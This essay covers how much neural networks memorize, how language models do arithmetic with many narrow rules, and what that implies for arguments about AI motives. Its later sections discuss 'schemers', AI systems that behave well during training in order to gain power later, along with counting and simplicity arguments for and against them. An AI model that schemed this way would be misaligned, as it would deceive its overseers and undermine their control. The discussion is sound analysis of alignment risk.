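Networks that learn random labels perfectly are the clearest evidence that training can end in a large lookup table. The function they learn is complex, so no shorter program can compute it. But networks have the same capacity to memorize when the task has a rule.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity in bits. They trained transformers with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on random sequences of 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If a sequence can be encoded in 100 bits using the trained model's predictions, the model has stored the other 604. The researchers summed the stored bits over the whole dataset and repeated this with larger datasets until the total stopped rising.

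The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. One with 6.9 million parameters held 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Using 32 bits of memory per parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the extra memory doesn't store data.

Other studies give different figures, partly because they use different data and train for different lengths of time.

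| Study | What the model memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| *Physics of Language Models* (2024) | Invented facts | About 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) | Random labels | 0.8 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) | Random sequences | At least 2 |

The last row concerns adapters, small sets of weights added to an already trained model. The figure is for one model. In several others, the adapter stored nothing by this measure when the dataset was large. Those adapters had learned that the tokens were random, which made even unseen sequences easier to encode, but 16,000 training steps were too few for them to learn any particular sequence. What a network memorizes therefore depends on training time as well as storage capacity.

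The number of facts a model stores rises with its parameter count consistently enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses stored facts to estimate the size of models whose developers haven't disclosed it.

Large language models can store far less than the data they train on. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of the raw text. In their own experiments on real text, models began to improve on new text only once the dataset exceeded their capacity. They suggest that a model with no room left for individual examples has to store what the examples have in common. With very large datasets, models reproduced passages from the training data no more often than passages they had never seen.

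This supports Ruffini's point about scarce memory, but scarcity can't explain the switch to the clock method. The table of 3,830 training answers takes about 26,000 bits. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, the lowest rate above, a network with 227,000 parameters could store all 12,769 answers twice over. Training still replaced the table because weight decay penalizes storage even when the network has plenty of capacity.

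### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found something between a table and a general method in four language models released between 2021 and 2024. The study used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and focused mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

To find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic, the researchers ran it on one problem, replaced one part's activity with its activity during another problem, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. That comes to about 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations, although some neurons serve more than one.

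Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. A computer procedure matched 91% of the neurons to patterns of this kind.

No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68, but several together can. Suppose one rule favors results from 150 to 180, another favors results that end in 8, and a third favors results from 140 to 165. Only 158, the correct answer, satisfies all three.

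Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy on the sums it applies to from 95% to an average of 66%. The model still solved many of these sums because other rules also supported the right answer. Switching off neurons for several rules that applied to a given sum reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

About 500,000 different addition problems have two numbers between 0 and 1,000 and a sum of at most 1,000. A set of 3,200 neurons is far smaller than a table of all the answers, but far larger than the method children learn, which needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. The model also makes mistakes. Surprisingly, the sums it got wrong had more applicable rules than the sums it got right, but those rules gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

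Pythia, a model whose developers published copies from throughout its training, showed no sign of a later switch to a general method. The rules already accounted for most of its arithmetic at step 23,000 and gradually approached their final form by step 143,000. Earlier copies were too poor at arithmetic to study.

The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons, which is a weakness. In the multiplication networks, a compact method looked irregular until someone found the right description, so the 3,200 neurons may have more structure than the list of rules suggests. But a complete general method wouldn't make these arithmetic mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues also caution that models that read numbers digit by digit may work differently.

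Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found methods working in parallel in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a substitute for part of the model from 30 million features, units that each usually respond to one recognizable concept. They then traced how these features affect each other on a given prompt and tested the result by changing the features' activity in the original model.

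Anthropic reported that a trained network used parallel pathways for addition. For 36 + 59, one pathway can estimate that the sum is in the nineties while another computes that it ends in 5. Together they give 95, and neither needs to carry a digit.

The model also completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by two routes at once, though a short program would use only one. One route goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. The other route goes directly from Dallas to Austin.

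These cases show that such mechanisms exist, but not that they are typical. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model does.

### Why training can end in piecemeal rules

Each narrow rule lowers the loss by itself. Before training, identifying one of about 1,000 possible results takes about 10 bits. A rule that limits the result to a range of 31 numbers leaves about 5 bits, whether or not the network has learned any other rule. A rule for the last digit alone leaves about 6.6 bits. The coupling width is therefore 1, and gradient training can add the rules one at a time. By contrast, a part that records a carried digit helps little until another part adds that digit in the right place.

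But general methods can grow gradually too. In the modular addition networks, the clock method strengthened steadily for thousands of passes before test accuracy rose. Varma and colleagues leave open why it grows more slowly than the table. Coupling may be part of the reason, but these experiments don't show that.

The rules also use storage that the designer has already provided. An unused neuron takes up the same memory and computing time as one that holds a rule for sums between 150 and 180. Weight decay penalizes using the neuron, but the reduction in training error may outweigh the penalty if the rule helps with many training examples.

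Finally, a network has a fixed number of layers and uses each one once per token. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, so it can't run a loop of 100 dependent steps before it produces the next token. The short parity program from the beginning needs one step per bit, and a network without enough layers would have to process many bits at once. A language model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, but in these arithmetic experiments it was prompted to answer immediately. Narrow rules fit within the limit because the network can apply them in parallel.

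### Length and speed in arguments about AI motives

Some arguments about dangerous AI depend on whether training is biased toward short programs. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, considers networks that search possible actions for ones that score well on an internal goal. A search procedure is a short way to describe a lot of behavior, so a bias toward short programs should favor it over a long list of rules. But searching takes many steps, so a bias toward fast programs should work against it.

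The arithmetic results are a reason to doubt the length argument, because the models used thousands of rules even though a short general method for addition exists. The modular addition networks are evidence for the argument. Nobody has measured how many parameters a network needs for an internal search compared with an equally capable set of rules, and the answer probably depends on the task.

The speed argument also needs some qualification, because a search that fits within the network's fixed number of layers adds nothing to the running time. A longer search can't run unless the model writes out its steps.

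In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith examined whether training could produce schemers, AI systems that behave well during training in order to gain power later. One argument he discusses is that a system that isn't scheming needs a goal close to the one it is trained for, which may take a long description. A schemer would behave well during training with almost any long-term goal, so training could give it a very simple one. But a schemer also has to reason about when to behave well, which takes more code and time.

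The argument therefore works only if the schemer's whole program is shorter, not just its goal. If a program's probability halves with every extra bit, a goal that saves 20 bits makes the program about a million times as likely, but 20 bits of extra reasoning would cancel this. Nobody has measured how many bits the goal saves or how many the extra reasoning adds.

It is also unclear whether training is sensitive to such small savings. A model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits, so 20 bits are less than a billionth of its capacity. In the Bayesian account of training, a 20-bit saving would still matter as much as in a tiny program. But Mingard and colleagues' calculation covered functions of only seven bits, and weight decay acts on the size of weights, which need not follow description length that closely.

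Belrose and Pope (2024) make a more basic objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. If "simple" means short in a language that gives likely programs short descriptions, calling schemers simple just repeats that they are likely. If "simple" has its everyday meaning, the argument needs evidence that training tends to produce networks that are simple in that sense. They think the known biases of networks count against scheming, because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, and a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues. This is plausible, but as a claim about motives it is no better tested than the argument they criticize.

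### Counting possible goals

Their main target is a different argument, made in Carlsmith's report. According to this argument, many different goals would lead an AI to scheme and still do well in training, while a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal. So there are "more" schemers, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove networks never generalize. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,100,828 functions assign a sum to every problem. Almost all the functions that fit the 992 examples get nearly all the other problems wrong, yet trained networks generalize to new problems.

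Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on other data while still fitting the training examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where chance is 50%. Their parameters were often close to those of an ordinary trained network that scored 98.5%.

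The comparison refutes only the kind of counting that gives every function equal weight. Counting programs or parameter settings instead correctly predicts that simple functions are more likely. A defender of the scheming argument could try to count the parameter settings that produce schemers, but nobody knows how to do this.

Another reply is that overfitting is no longer a serious problem because researchers spent decades developing networks and training methods that avoid it, but they haven't had the same chance to learn how to avoid scheming. This weakens the comparison between overfitting and scheming, but it doesn't provide the missing count.

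Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument, that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious attention unless something rules it out. Belrose and Pope respond that one could say the same about overfitting. But the looser version claims less, and even a low probability can deserve attention if the outcome would be very bad.

The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* uses a puzzle about circles to show how much depends on what one counts. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random distance from the center along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random within the circle. Likewise, "a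 random AI" has no definite probability of being friendly until someone specifies how to choose it.

One commenter argued that if the weights of an enormous transformer were drawn at random, only a tiny fraction of the highly intelligent networks would be friendly. The essay's author replied that perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produced legs many times because they are useful. The author accepts that counting gives some evidence, but thinks this evidence is weaker the less the count resembles real training. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such arguments to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare to have arisen by chance, which ignores that selection can favor each small improvement.

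| Argument | What it assumes about length or number | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training favors internal search because it is short | A search takes less of the network than equally good rules | No |
| Training avoids internal search because it is slow | Extra steps cost something or exceed the available layers | The number of layers is known, but not how many a search would need |
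| Schemers have simpler goals | The shorter goal outweighs the extra reasoning, and training is sensitive to the difference | No |
| There are more possible schemers | Training is about equally likely to produce each possible goal | No, and the same assumption fails for functions |

All four also treat a goal or a search as a distinct part of the network, which Belrose and Pope doubt. They expect a network to learn many rules that apply in different situations, and they see goals as people's descriptions of the resulting behavior. The arithmetic results fit this view, since no single procedure handled even addition.

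But Lindsey and colleagues also found planning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the second line. Changing those features changed the ending. The researchers found such planned words in about half the poems they examined. A network can therefore represent a target, in the limited sense that a feature for a later word shapes the words before it. But a target that lasts for one line is very different from a goal that lasts throughout training.
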